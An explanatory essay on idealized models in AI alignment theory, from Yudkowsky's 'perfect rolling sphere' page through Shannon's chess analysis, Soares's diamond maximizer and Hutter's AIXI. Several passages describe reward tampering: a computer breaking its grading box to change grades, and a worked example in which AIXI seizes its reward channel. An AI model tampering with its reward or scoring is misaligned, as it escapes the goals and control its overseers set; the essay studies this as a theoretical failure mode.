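# The "perfect rolling sphere" defense of idealized models in AI alignment theory

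## What the page says, and the physics it borrows

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a model a "perfect rolling sphere" if it is too simple to exist in reality but has to be understood before the realistic case. Yudkowsky writes about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In the mid-2010s MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, also called "highly reliable agent design", which is mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. MIRI hoped this theory would help with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody could build the agents in this mathematics, and people reasonably asked what they had to do with real software. Yudkowsky gave much of his answer on Arbital, an explanatory wiki that the forum LessWrong now hosts. He wrote most of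 its alignment pages.

The rolling sphere page is the shortest part of that answer and does not mention AI, but companion pages apply its idea to AI. One calls AIXI, an uncomputable agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory. Others argue for first working out what a program would do with unlimited computing power.

### The joke and the two claims

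A physics blog at the University of Waikato tells the joke behind the name. A gambler asks a geneticist, a statistician and a physicist to pick the winner of the Melbourne Cup. The geneticist gives up on the breeding lines, and the statistician finds the past results too variable. After a day, the physicist returns with a page of equations and picks Delightful Dobbin, which finishes last. The physicist then explains that the calculation assumed a spherical horse rolling through a vacuum. *The best physics humour ever* (Crease, 2003) reports that about a dozen *Physics World* readers sent in versions with a racehorse, a dairy cow or a laying hen. The cow version is the best known, and "spherical cow" has become scientists' shorthand for a drastically simplified model.

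Yudkowsky, in *Perfect rolling sphere*, takes the horse-race version and defends the physicist's habit. The page is four sentences long and bears the date 17 December 2015, though another copy of *Perfect rolling sphere*, with the same wording, gives a last edit of 31 March 2016. After the definition and the joke come two claims:

- (a) The ideal is often a good approximation. A perfect rolling sphere does well enough as a stand-in for a roughly spherical wooden ball moving down an iron trough in air.
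- (b) The ideal has to come first. One probably cannot analyze the realistic case before understanding the perfect sphere.

Yudkowsky introduces (b) with the words "More importantly". An earlier draft joined the two claims with a plain "or", so the ranking came in revision. The philosopher of science Mäki, in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, distinguishes the "negligibility" of an idealization from its "early-step status". Roughly, (a) asserts negligibility and (b) asserts that the ideal is an early step.

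Evidence that the ideal and the real thing behave differently counts against (a) but not (b), because studying a poor predictor can still be a necessary stage in learning. Claim (b) is in doubt if people have analyzed the realistic case without first studying the ideal. A narrower problem for (b) is an ideal that teaches nothing about the real thing, as in the joke. The physicist understands the spherical horse completely but learns nothing about the race, because races depend on legs, breeding and the jockey, and a sphere has none of them. Mastering an ideal therefore helps only if the ideal keeps whatever governs the real thing. A perfect sphere obviously does this for a wooden ball, which is Yudkowsky's own example. The page gives no rule for deciding whether a case is like the ball or the horse, and much of the argument over agent foundations is about which of the two an AI system resembles.

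### A ball on a slope

The physics is worth doing properly, since the defense borrows its authority. Take a uniform ball of mass m and radius R on a slope of angle θ. Gravity pulls it down the slope with force mg sin θ, and friction f acts up the slope at the point of contact. The Santa Fe Institute's *Rolling Down an Incline* sets out the two equations. For the motion down the slope,

mg sin θ − f = ma.

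For the spin, the torque fR equals the ball's moment of inertia, (2/5)mR², times its angular acceleration, which rolling without slipping fixes at a/R. That gives f = (2/5)ma. Put this into the first equation and the mass cancels:

a = (5/7) g sin θ.

On a gentle slope with sin θ = 0.1, the ball accelerates at about 0.70 m/s² and covers 2 metres in about 2.4 seconds. A block sliding without friction would accelerate at g sin θ, or 0.98 m/s², and take about 2.0 seconds. The ball is slower because the friction that makes it turn also holds it back, as the course site HippoCampus explains.

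The page describes a rolling sphere, which needs friction to start turning on a slope, so "frictionless sphere", as people sometimes call it, is imprecise. On a truly frictionless slope, a ball released from rest would slide like the block without turning and arrive 0.4 seconds early. Rolling does not need much friction. From the equations above, the minimum coefficient is (2/7) tan θ, or 0.029 on this slope, a result Gottlieb sets as an exercise in *roll without slipping*. The ideal leaves out a different kind of friction, the resistance from small dents and bumps that drains energy as the ball rolls, so even in this textbook case the modeler has to know which friction to keep.

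Air drag and an uneven surface both slow a real ball. Drag grows with the square of the speed. A wooden ball 6 cm across and weighing about 80 grams would reach the bottom of the slope at 1.7 m/s, where drag is roughly 3% of gravity's pull along the slope. Over the whole run, drag would delay the ball by about 0.006 seconds. To account for an uneven surface, we replace sin θ in the formula with sin θ − c cos θ, where c is the coefficient of rolling resistance. Ignoring air drag, an experimenter can measure c by tilting the track until a ball, once pushed, rolls at a constant speed; c is the tangent of that angle. A value of 0.002 would delay the ball by another 0.02 seconds.

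Yudkowsky's iron trough can matter far more than either. If the trough is a right-angled V, the ball rests on two points instead of one, and the line between those points is only R/√2 from its center. The ball has to spin faster for the same forward speed, so the factor 5/7 falls to 5/9 and the run takes 2.7 seconds, 13% longer than the ideal on a flat slope. This result counts against claim (a) but supports claim (b) fairly well, because the same two equations, with one length changed, give the new time and the reason for it.

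Someone with a stopwatch could have measured the 2.7 seconds without any theory. So even here, (b) holds only if "analyze" means explaining the motion, or predicting it on a trough nobody has tried yet. The advantage theory gives is modest when people can run the trial as often as they like, and larger when they can't.

### Which kind of idealization

The corrections above were added one at a time, each as its own term. Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) named this practice, in which the modeler distorts a system to make it tractable and expects to be able to restore the complications later. Galileo studied falling bodies in the least resistant medium he could get and treated the result as close to what would happen in a vacuum. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) says that such a distortion is no longer justified once better mathematics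 or computers make it unnecessary.

Minimal models have another purpose. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg calls a model "minimalist" if it includes only the core causes of a phenomenon. The false assumptions in such a model are meant to stay. A standard example is deriving Boyle's law by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't affect the prediction, so the reader can learn from their omission that they are irrelevant.

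The rolling sphere page's defense depends on Galilean idealization, because claim (b) is that a realistic analysis can be reached by building on the idealized one. A minimal model doesn't imply this. One could instead defend an ideal agent as a minimal model that isolates the cause of some failure real systems will share, but this would require evidence that the cause is at work in real systems. A weaker defense is that a result about an ideal agent might show that a difficulty is possible, without being a first step toward the analysis of any machine. The Hawk-Dove game, which Rohwer and Rice describe, has this sort of value. In it, animals in an infinite, asexually reproducing population either escalate a fight or back down. The game represents no actual species, but it shows that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in combat, which many biologists had thought required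 selection between groups.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits Ronald Laymon with one test of whether a Galilean idealization is sound. As a system gets closer to the ideal, its behavior must get closer to the ideal's behavior. The ball on the flat slope passes this test, because its time falls steadily toward 2.4 seconds as the air gets thinner and the surface smoother. Some systems fail because their behavior exactly at the limit differs from their behavior anywhere near it. The theory of phase transitions, such as boiling, contains limits of this kind.

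Some idealizations fail the check. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give Einstein's static universe and the mechanical ether as examples. They also argue that the check need not be complete. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added it, predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, and recovered Bohr's results for slow electrons. The proton in Sommerfeld's model still had no internal structure, but the partial correction gave physicists some justification for using Bohr's model within its range. By that standard, a defender of ideal agents does not need a complete theory of real ones, and one or two corrections that demonstrably worked would provide substantial support.

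Knuuttila and Morgan raise a difficulty for the whole picture in *Deidealization*. Scientists usually start with something simple and add to it rather than simplifying the full system, so they have no list of simplifications to reverse. This matches Yudkowsky's account of the order in which people work, but it leaves no guarantee that a given simple model can be developed into a realistic one.

### The rocket version

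Yudkowsky later developed the analogy at much greater length in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world where people have airplanes and talk about rockets but have not discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Alfonso, a skeptic, assumes that a pilot will reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and steering. Beth worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at any celestial body, and that pointing the nose at the Moon will not get it there.

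Her institute studies the "tiling positions" problem: how to fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere, so that it circles the planet and keeps returning to its starting point. The cannonball stands for the tiling agent, one of MIRI's research problems. A tiling agent approves building a successor with the same goals, which can do the same in turn. Another of Beth's projects, "logical undiscreteness", is calculus as it looks to people who don't have it yet, and it stands for MIRI's work on reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts.

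Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees and says he is drawing too straight a line from the mathematics to a rocket design, which gives up claim (a) almost entirely. She relies instead on a reversed form of (b), arguing that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She also argues, as the rolling sphere page does not, that with a simple model two people can establish that one of them is wrong. A realistically complicated design is too vague to refute, because its inventor can answer every objection by saying that *this* rocket won't do that. On whether the cannonball is the right simple model, Beth admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions matter.

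The reader does know the answer to the cannonball problem, and this is the dialogue's weakness as an argument. In our physics, the required speed at ground level is √(gR), with R now the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 km/s. The International Space Station, some 400 km up, travels at about 7.7 km/s. The idealization worked on something that was already close to a sphere, unlike a horse. Anyone reading Beth's lines has that success in mind and credits it to tiling agents, which have had no comparable success.

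Several readers made similar complaints. One, reviewing the dialogue in 2020, thought the analogy unfairly favored MIRI, if unintentionally. The reviewer argued that someone who can predict trajectories and get a rocket into space has most of what a trip to the Moon requires, whereas a theory of how an ideal agent decides doesn't settle what the agent will want or which controls its builders could use. The reviewer also noted that a skeptic in Beth's world could propose launching rockets and learning from the misses. MIRI would answer that a failed superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it, but the dialogue does not make that argument. A later writer who is sympathetic to agent foundations found the comparison misleading because physicists could find the laws of motion only by watching matter move. More data on cannonballs would therefore never have hurt, which makes Beth's preference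 for theory over experiment hard to understand.

Newton published his mechanics in 1687, and the Moon landing came in 1969. In between, chemists had to find fuels that were powerful enough and did not explode in storage; experimenters in the 1920s and 1930s lost fingers to an oxidizer called tetranitromethane. Engineers also needed new materials, models of the stresses on every part, and radios to monitor the craft. Another reader of the dialogue reviewed this history and concluded that the theory was necessary but far from sufficient. The history is consistent with claim (b), which is only that the theory is necessary. Beth also claims that the theory of trajectories will probably take the most total work of any safety problem and is therefore the most urgent. The Moon landing doesn't support this, since the basic mechanics was known long before the fuels were.

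## The argument for assuming unlimited computing power first

On another Arbital page, Yudkowsky applies the rolling sphere's order of work to AI. When nobody knows how to solve an alignment problem, he suggests looking first for an unbounded solution, a fully specified program that would solve the problem if it had more computing power than is physically possible. He leaves until later the search for a bounded solution, which would work on a computer that someone could build. He uses the term "unbounded analysis" for working out what a program would do with physically impossible amounts of computing power.

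People also say "unbounded" of agents that are idealized in other ways, so Yudkowsky uses a separate word, "unrealistic", for setups in which the agent

- knows its environment perfectly;
- can simulate the whole environment, because the agent is larger than it or because it is very simple;
- acts in turns, while the environment waits for its move;
- is separate from the environment except for its inputs and outputs (the Cartesian boundary).

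In chess, all four assumptions are close to true. The players know the rules, the board is small, they take turns, and nothing on the board can physically alter a player's brain. Chess is Yudkowsky's cleanest example, and also an unusually easy one, because a theory of perfect chess has to idealize almost only computing power.

### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited a cabinet in America that appeared to play chess by clockwork. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no pure machine could play chess, and thought one could prove this mathematically. He reasoned that wheels can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last. Even if the machine's own movements were fixed, he added, its opponent's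 free choices would keep interrupting them.

A machine can play chess without knowing what its opponent will do, which Poe missed. It needs a fixed rule that gives a reply to any position, and Claude Shannon supplied one in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The rule scores every finished game +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, then works backward. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions White can reach from it, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest score among those Black can reach. A game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends, and the scores eventually reach the opening position. A machine that always moves to the position with the best score for its side plays perfectly.

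Shannon also worked out why nobody could run this program. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰ games. At one game per microsecond, he wrote, choosing the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years. His lower bound is correct, but 10¹²⁰ microseconds is actually about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, puts the speedup from modern hardware at about 10⁸, which still leaves 3 × 10⁹⁸ years.

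Shannon's practical proposal still alternated between the highest and lowest scores, but it stopped after a few moves and estimated the score by counting material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and adjusting for things like weak pawns. Later programmers found that they could also skip much of the search without changing its result, using a method called alpha-beta pruning. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6. Once the program has calculated that the first move secures +1, it can abandon the second as soon as it finds any reply scoring less than that. Programmers needed this and several other ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

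The ideal turned out to be a better guide than many practitioners expected. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, early programmers preferred a selective search that looked only at promising moves. In the 1970s, with faster machines and better algorithms, programs that searched every move to a fixed depth overtook selective ones, and most programs today are closer to the fixed-depth kind. Chess therefore supports the rolling-sphere defense, although a machine could play part of the game without a theory of perfect chess. In 1914 the engineer Torres y Quevedo built one that forced checkmate with a king and rook against a king, using explicit rules for that one ending.

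### A Jupiter-sized computer told to make diamond

Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined. In a 2015 MIRI essay, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, tried to show what happens when a goal is simple to state but hard to give to a machine. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, and asked what program it should run to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and the computer may take anything apart to get the carbon.

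Soares split the program's work into three steps: build a model of the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and rank the outcomes. The first step has a known brute-force method, which is roughly how AIXI works. The computer treats every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. It throws out the programs that contradict its observations and, among the rest, gives more weight to shorter ones.

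The method is enough if the computer receives a score from its environment. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and grades the answers. The computer runs each hypothesis forward to find which answers lead to high grades, without needing to know what is going on inside the hypothesis. Soares concluded that researchers already knew how to solve computer vision and language by brute force. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and change the grades.

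No such box measures how much diamond the universe contains, so the computer has to count the diamond in each predicted future, and nobody can write the function that does this. The hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nothing in them is labeled "carbon atom". If a programmer did find a way to add the label, it would still have to apply after the computer replaced a model made of atoms with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. More computing power makes the computer better at predicting its observations, but it doesn't make the hypotheses easier to read.

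Together, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on three premises:

1. If a problem can't be solved with unlimited computing power, it can't be solved with less.
2. If nobody can state a solution that uses unlimited computing power, people are confused about the problem.
3. The best place to attack a confusion is the simplest setting that still contains it.

### Can more computing power make a problem harder?

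If "solved" means that a suitable program exists, the first premise is almost trivially true, because any program that runs on a laptop also runs on the Jupiter-sized computer. When a critic suggested that extra computing power might make a problem harder, Soares replied that one can always choose not to use it.

That reply fails when other agents are involved. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a game in which two players meet for a known number of rounds. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Perfect reasoners defect in every round. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so both will, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In 1985 Abraham Neyman proved that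 cooperation becomes stable if both players are simple machines with too little memory to count the rounds.

A ten-round game shows why. One player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round, which takes only two memory states. The other player earns 30 points by cooperating throughout, 29 by defecting from round nine onward, and 31 by defecting only in round ten. Defecting therefore raises the score only if it is saved for the last round, and a machine with fewer than ten states can't time it. While its opponent keeps cooperating, the machine must return to an earlier state by round ten and repeat what it did before. A player with a bigger memory can restore cooperation by promising not to use it only if the opponent has some reason to believe the promise. The premise still holds for one machine with a fixed task.

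The argument for unbounded analysis concerns what researchers can write down, but people often obtain programs that they could not have written. They choose a score and train a neural network until it scores well. Soares replied that, in ordinary cases, deep learning is a practical way to solve problems that researchers already knew how to brute-force, since "search every program for the one with the best score" is itself an unbounded solution. On this view, training is not a counterexample as long as the score measures what people want.

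With diamond, a plan can score highly without achieving the goal, so less computing power might actually help. An unlimited search for high scores finds the plan that tampers with the scoring. A weaker training process might never find that plan, and might produce a system that aims at diamond instead. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a scenario like this, in which relatively simple training techniques give an AI a lasting aim of making lots of diamonds, though not of making the most possible. The scenario doesn't depend on anyone stating an unbounded solution. Soares objected, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, that the system might instead acquire aims concerning glittering things, or being near diamond. The proposal's author agreed that this was a main way the plan could fail but thought that fairly simple interventions would plausibly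 fix it. If the plan worked, the trained program would also run on the Jupiter-sized computer, so the premise about existence would still hold. But it would no longer follow that researchers who can't state a solution aren't ready to build one.

### What an unwritten program reveals

Yudkowsky defends the second premise with a story about an imaginary philosopher of chess. The philosopher says that an ideal program chooses the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and represents this goodness with a Greek letter. A programmer implementing the theory writes the code that displays the board and reads the moves, and uses random numbers for goodness. The programmer notices that nobody has said how to compute goodness only after finishing everything else. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice such gaps much sooner by trying to outline the program on a whiteboard.

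This is a good way to discover that an idea is missing, and Poe could have used it, but it doesn't reveal what kind of idea is needed. The function that counts diamond might need a concept as compact as the game tree, or it might need a large part of what people know about the physical world. Jacob Cannell, who debated the essay with Soares in the LessWrong comments, suspected the latter. He thought that programmers would have to transfer much of their own model of the world into the machine, and that the diamond problem was therefore about as hard as building a friendly AI. If he was right, replacing human values with diamond simplifies the problem much less than it seems to.

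An unbounded solution also doesn't prove that the confusion is gone. Shannon described a second perfect chess player, a dictionary giving the right move for each of roughly 10⁴³ positions. With unlimited computing power it's as good as the search, but someone could own the finished dictionary and understand nothing about chess. Aaronson gives the example of the largest known prime in 2011, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Anyone can write a program guaranteed to find the next prime by testing each larger number in turn, but nobody would say they know what that prime is. He suggests that we know the first prime and not the second because there is a fast method for producing the digits of the first and no known fast method for the second.

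### Is the unlimited case the simple one?

For the third premise, Yudkowsky goes back to Poe. Someone who doubts that machines can play chess would learn little from Deep Blue's code, which is full of devices for saving time, and a great deal from Shannon's outline. Yudkowsky gives three further reasons for working in simplified settings:

- A precise specification can be refuted, as Beth argued in the rocket dialogue. Nobody could explain away the criticism that AIXI would seize control of its own reward.
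- More advanced agents may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs made moves that looked peculiar to their algorithms, whereas modern ones seem simply to make good moves.
- Running code is often a poor fit. The AI programs of the time could not reason freely about modifying themselves, so researchers who wanted to study that had an easier time with proofs about an ideal agent than with a small demonstration.

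The first reason is good, but it is an argument for precision and has little to do with unlimited computing power, because a researcher can specify a slow machine with a small memory just as exactly.

Cannell thought that the unlimited setting was misleading. He thought it reflected an old style of computer science that looks for exact solutions, and he compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation that takes some amount of computing power. The workable way to simulate an infinite universe, which some games use, is to compute only what the player can see, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the world. Someone who imagines a vast computer will instead think about how to simulate all of it. He raised a similar worry about values. Given unlimited computing power, a designer is tempted to extrapolate the world far into the future,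 where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and then has to define what is good across all of them. Children instead start with a small model of the world, and their values grow along with it.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, applied this to the part of the diamond problem that Soares had stressed. He suggested that the puzzle about carbon atoms comes from picturing intelligence as something like AIXI, which has enough computing power to use a single true model and derive everything from its lowest level. The worry is then what the agent will do when it learns that the true model contains no carbon atoms. A system with limited resources never has one true model. It keeps several and switches among them, using the finer ones only when the added precision justifies the extra time. Its designers need to make sure that the right arrangement of particles in the fine model corresponds to "carbon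 atom" in the coarse one, and that the system keeps judging outcomes by that concept whichever model it is using. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this in the normal course of their work, because any generally intelligent system would need a solution.

Sotala's version better describes anything that people might build, and it keeps much of what Soares found. Someone still has to connect the concept of diamond to a model that doesn't mention it, a difficulty Soares had used the Jupiter-sized computer to show. His essay had also already asked for models with several levels, arguing that humans reason outward from people and rocks and never know whether they have reached the most fundamental level. The two men disagreed mostly about who would solve the problem, and whether by theory or by experiment.

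Soares answered Cannell with the example of the expert systems of the 1970s, which used a mass of ad hoc rules to reason from databases of logical sentences. Their builders could have said that exact solutions were impossible and that complicated heuristics were the only option. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and a whole class of ad hoc systems became obsolete. Soares believed that AI still lacked tools that important. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, vision and speech, hand-built systems had lasted for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

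Pearl is an odd example for Soares to pick. The unbounded solution to reasoning under uncertainty was already known, which is to list the probability of every combination of facts and update the list by Bayes's rule. For 30 yes-or-no facts, that takes about a billion numbers. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a graphical model needs no more than 240. Much of Pearl's contribution was therefore a way to reason with limited memory. He did build on the unbounded solution, as the designers of chess programs did, and in both fields it had been known for years before anyone found the idea that made it practical.

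### Starting from a limited machine

Stuart Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed putting the limits into the ideal itself. They observed that AI had mostly pursued what they called calculative rationality, the property of a program that eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program with this property may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs. For a machine M in an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

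l* = the program l in L(M) with the greatest V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of programs that M can run and V is the value of what happens when it runs them.

One of their examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline comes at a random time within ten seconds, and the machine returns the best answer it has finished. With unlimited speed, the machine should always use the third procedure and score 0.7. At its real speed, that procedure finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time and scores 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one scores 0.25 on average, and no other sequence does better. Someone who started from the ideal and tried to approximate it would work on the wrong procedure.

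Russell and Subramanian suspected this was common. They believed, but said they had not proved, that designs that work in principle may be poor starting points for designs that work in practice. They also granted that John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, had probably been right to put capability in principle first when the field was young. Yudkowsky says something similar about alignment.

Their own starting point has drawbacks for a safety researcher. They could prove optimality only for very simple agents, and they expected the strict version of the ideal to be hard to reach for larger ones. They accepted that the best procedure for a limited machine may be neither elegant nor illuminating, whereas Soares wanted a theory so that programmers would understand a powerful system before they switched it on. Their approach also needs a given V, so a designer who wants a bounded-optimal diamond-maker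 must already be able to score outcomes by how much diamond they contain.

Aaronson argues more broadly for taking limits on computing power seriously from the start. Computer scientists usually call a program efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. He argues that this difference matters as much as the difference between solvable and unsolvable problems. A computer can in principle decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but the universe would run down before it finished. Kurt Gödel noted in 1956 that a fast method for the same task would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. An analysis that assumes unlimited computing power treats the two methods as equivalent.

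He suggests that considering efficiency tends to help when people ask whether a fact explains anything, but not when they ask only whether one fact determines another. By that test, unlimited computing power is a reasonable assumption for asking whether a definition of diamond picks out the right things, but a risky one for asking how a system will represent them. Some results about ideal agents carry over to limited ones and others do not, as researchers found by analyzing the limited agents. Robert Aumann proved that perfect Bayesian reasoners who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, and Aaronson showed that this still holds when they can exchange only a limited amount of information. The proof that rational players defect in every round, however, fails when the players' memory is limited.

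## Two idealized agents: AIXI and the tiling agent

AIXI is the rolling sphere of agent theory. According to Arbital's *AIXI* page, it could solve roughly every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilization could. Hutter defined it in a single equation, so readers can work out what it would do.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It is the exact form of the brute-force method that Soares gave his Jupiter-sized computer. The data are a string of bits, and each program that has printed them correctly so far gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The forecast for the next bit is the weighted average of these programs' predictions. If some program generates the data, the number of wrong forecasts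 is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will.

Hutter added actions. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. A hypothesis is now a program p that reads the actions and prints the percepts. The total weight of the hypotheses on which actions a₁…aₘ lead to percepts e₁…eₘ is

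ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

Here U is a universal machine, in effect the programming language, and m is the last step the agent cares about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a form of the rule for acting that comes to this:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

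Each max or Σ ranges over the symbol in parentheses after it, and argmax returns the action that gives the largest total. The calculation starts at the right of the formula. It multiplies the reward in each possible future by the weight of the hypotheses that predict that future, finds the best final action, and works back to the present. Shannon's perfect chess player also works backward, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over the environment's possible replies.

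In a simple example, AIXI chooses once between actions A and B, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. Under the second, which is 13 bits long, B seizes the reward channel and gives 10, while A gives 0. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The three extra bits give the second hypothesis one-eighth the weight of the first, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. A's expected reward is 8/9 × 1 = 0.89 and B's is 1/9 × 10 = 1.11, so AIXI chooses B.

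Because the equation is exact, nobody could dismiss this failure, and researchers have built on it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the finding that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward. It presents a new design that keeps AIXI's main ideas, proves a safety result for it, and argues that people could, in the limit, direct the agent to solve arbitrary tasks at least as well as humans do.

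### The choice of programming language

The lengths in the example depend on U. A different language might need more bits to describe the seizure of the reward channel:

| Length of the second hypothesis | Value of A | Value of B | AIXI takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 bits | 0.89 | 1.11 | B |
| 14 bits | 0.94 | 0.59 | A |
| 16 bits | 0.98 | 0.15 | A |

One bit is enough to reverse the decision. The choice of language matters much less for pure prediction, where changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Many people expected something similar of AIXI, and in this example the damage would be small, because one trial of either action shows which hypothesis is wrong.

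Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection in general. They chose an arbitrary computable policy, which could be as foolish as doing nothing, and imagined an environment that behaves normally until the agent deviates from the policy, and gives zero reward forever after. They constructed a language in which this environment has a very large weight. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment, because it looks exactly like a normal one.

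With rewards between 0 and 1, their construction can give the punishing environment 99% of the weight. Deviating from the policy then has an expected reward below 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy unless it expects even less reward from doing so. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. The new language can run any program written in the old one with about 7 extra bits, so in that respect the two are not very different.

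Another of their languages makes AIXI indifferent among all actions up to a fixed final step. Every program in this language begins with bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scrambling strings have the same weight, so the expected percepts are the same whatever the agent does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from acting at all.

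These results also affect what it means to call AIXI optimal. A standard measure of intelligence, from Shane Legg and Hutter, is a policy's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same language as the agent, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the languages differ. A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second where their actions first differ.

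*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence, specifying that no other agent has a higher expected reward "under this prior". The claim about expected reward is true by definition. Leike and Hutter regard their own languages as unnatural and would like a principle that excludes them, but the one serious attempt to find one that they describe, by Markus Müller, failed. Adding exploration to AIXI would let it escape a bad prior in the long run, but only by trying actions to which it assigns a very high probability of disaster.

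There are as many AIXIs as programming languages, whereas a wooden ball has only one perfect sphere to resemble. Laymon's test is whether a system behaves more like the ideal as it gets closer to it. We can't apply that test until someone specifies which AIXI a real system is supposed to approach. Arbital's claim about intergalactic civilizations is plausible if AIXI is defined using a reasonable language, but false for some others.

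### Dropping an anvil

AIXI can consider that an action might corrupt its rewards, because they are among its inputs, but it can't consider that an action might damage the process that makes its choices. Every hypothesis takes the actions as given and predicts only the resulting inputs. This is the Cartesian boundary, and Wyeth and Hutter compare it to playing a video game, where nothing on the screen can alter the player's mind. A robot controlled by AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen.

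A related problem is that AIXI is uncomputable but its hypotheses are computable, so none of them can contain AIXI itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast AIXI with an agent that is smaller than its environment and made of the same stuff. They would like to understand this agent as well as they feel they understand AIXI.

It is easy to appear to repair the equation. One could write

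value of an action = expected reward, calculated as before, + R,

where R covers everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. Yudkowsky warns against residual terms like this. Nobody has said how to compute R, so the formula is no longer a program that would run on an unlimited computer, and the whole anvil problem is now inside one letter. He thinks a paper that is very easy to write is often a sign of this mistake.

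Hutter does not think AIXI would drop the anvil. He has pointed out that people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it sometimes injure themselves badly. Engineers could imitate pain by lowering AIXI's reward whenever its body was at risk.

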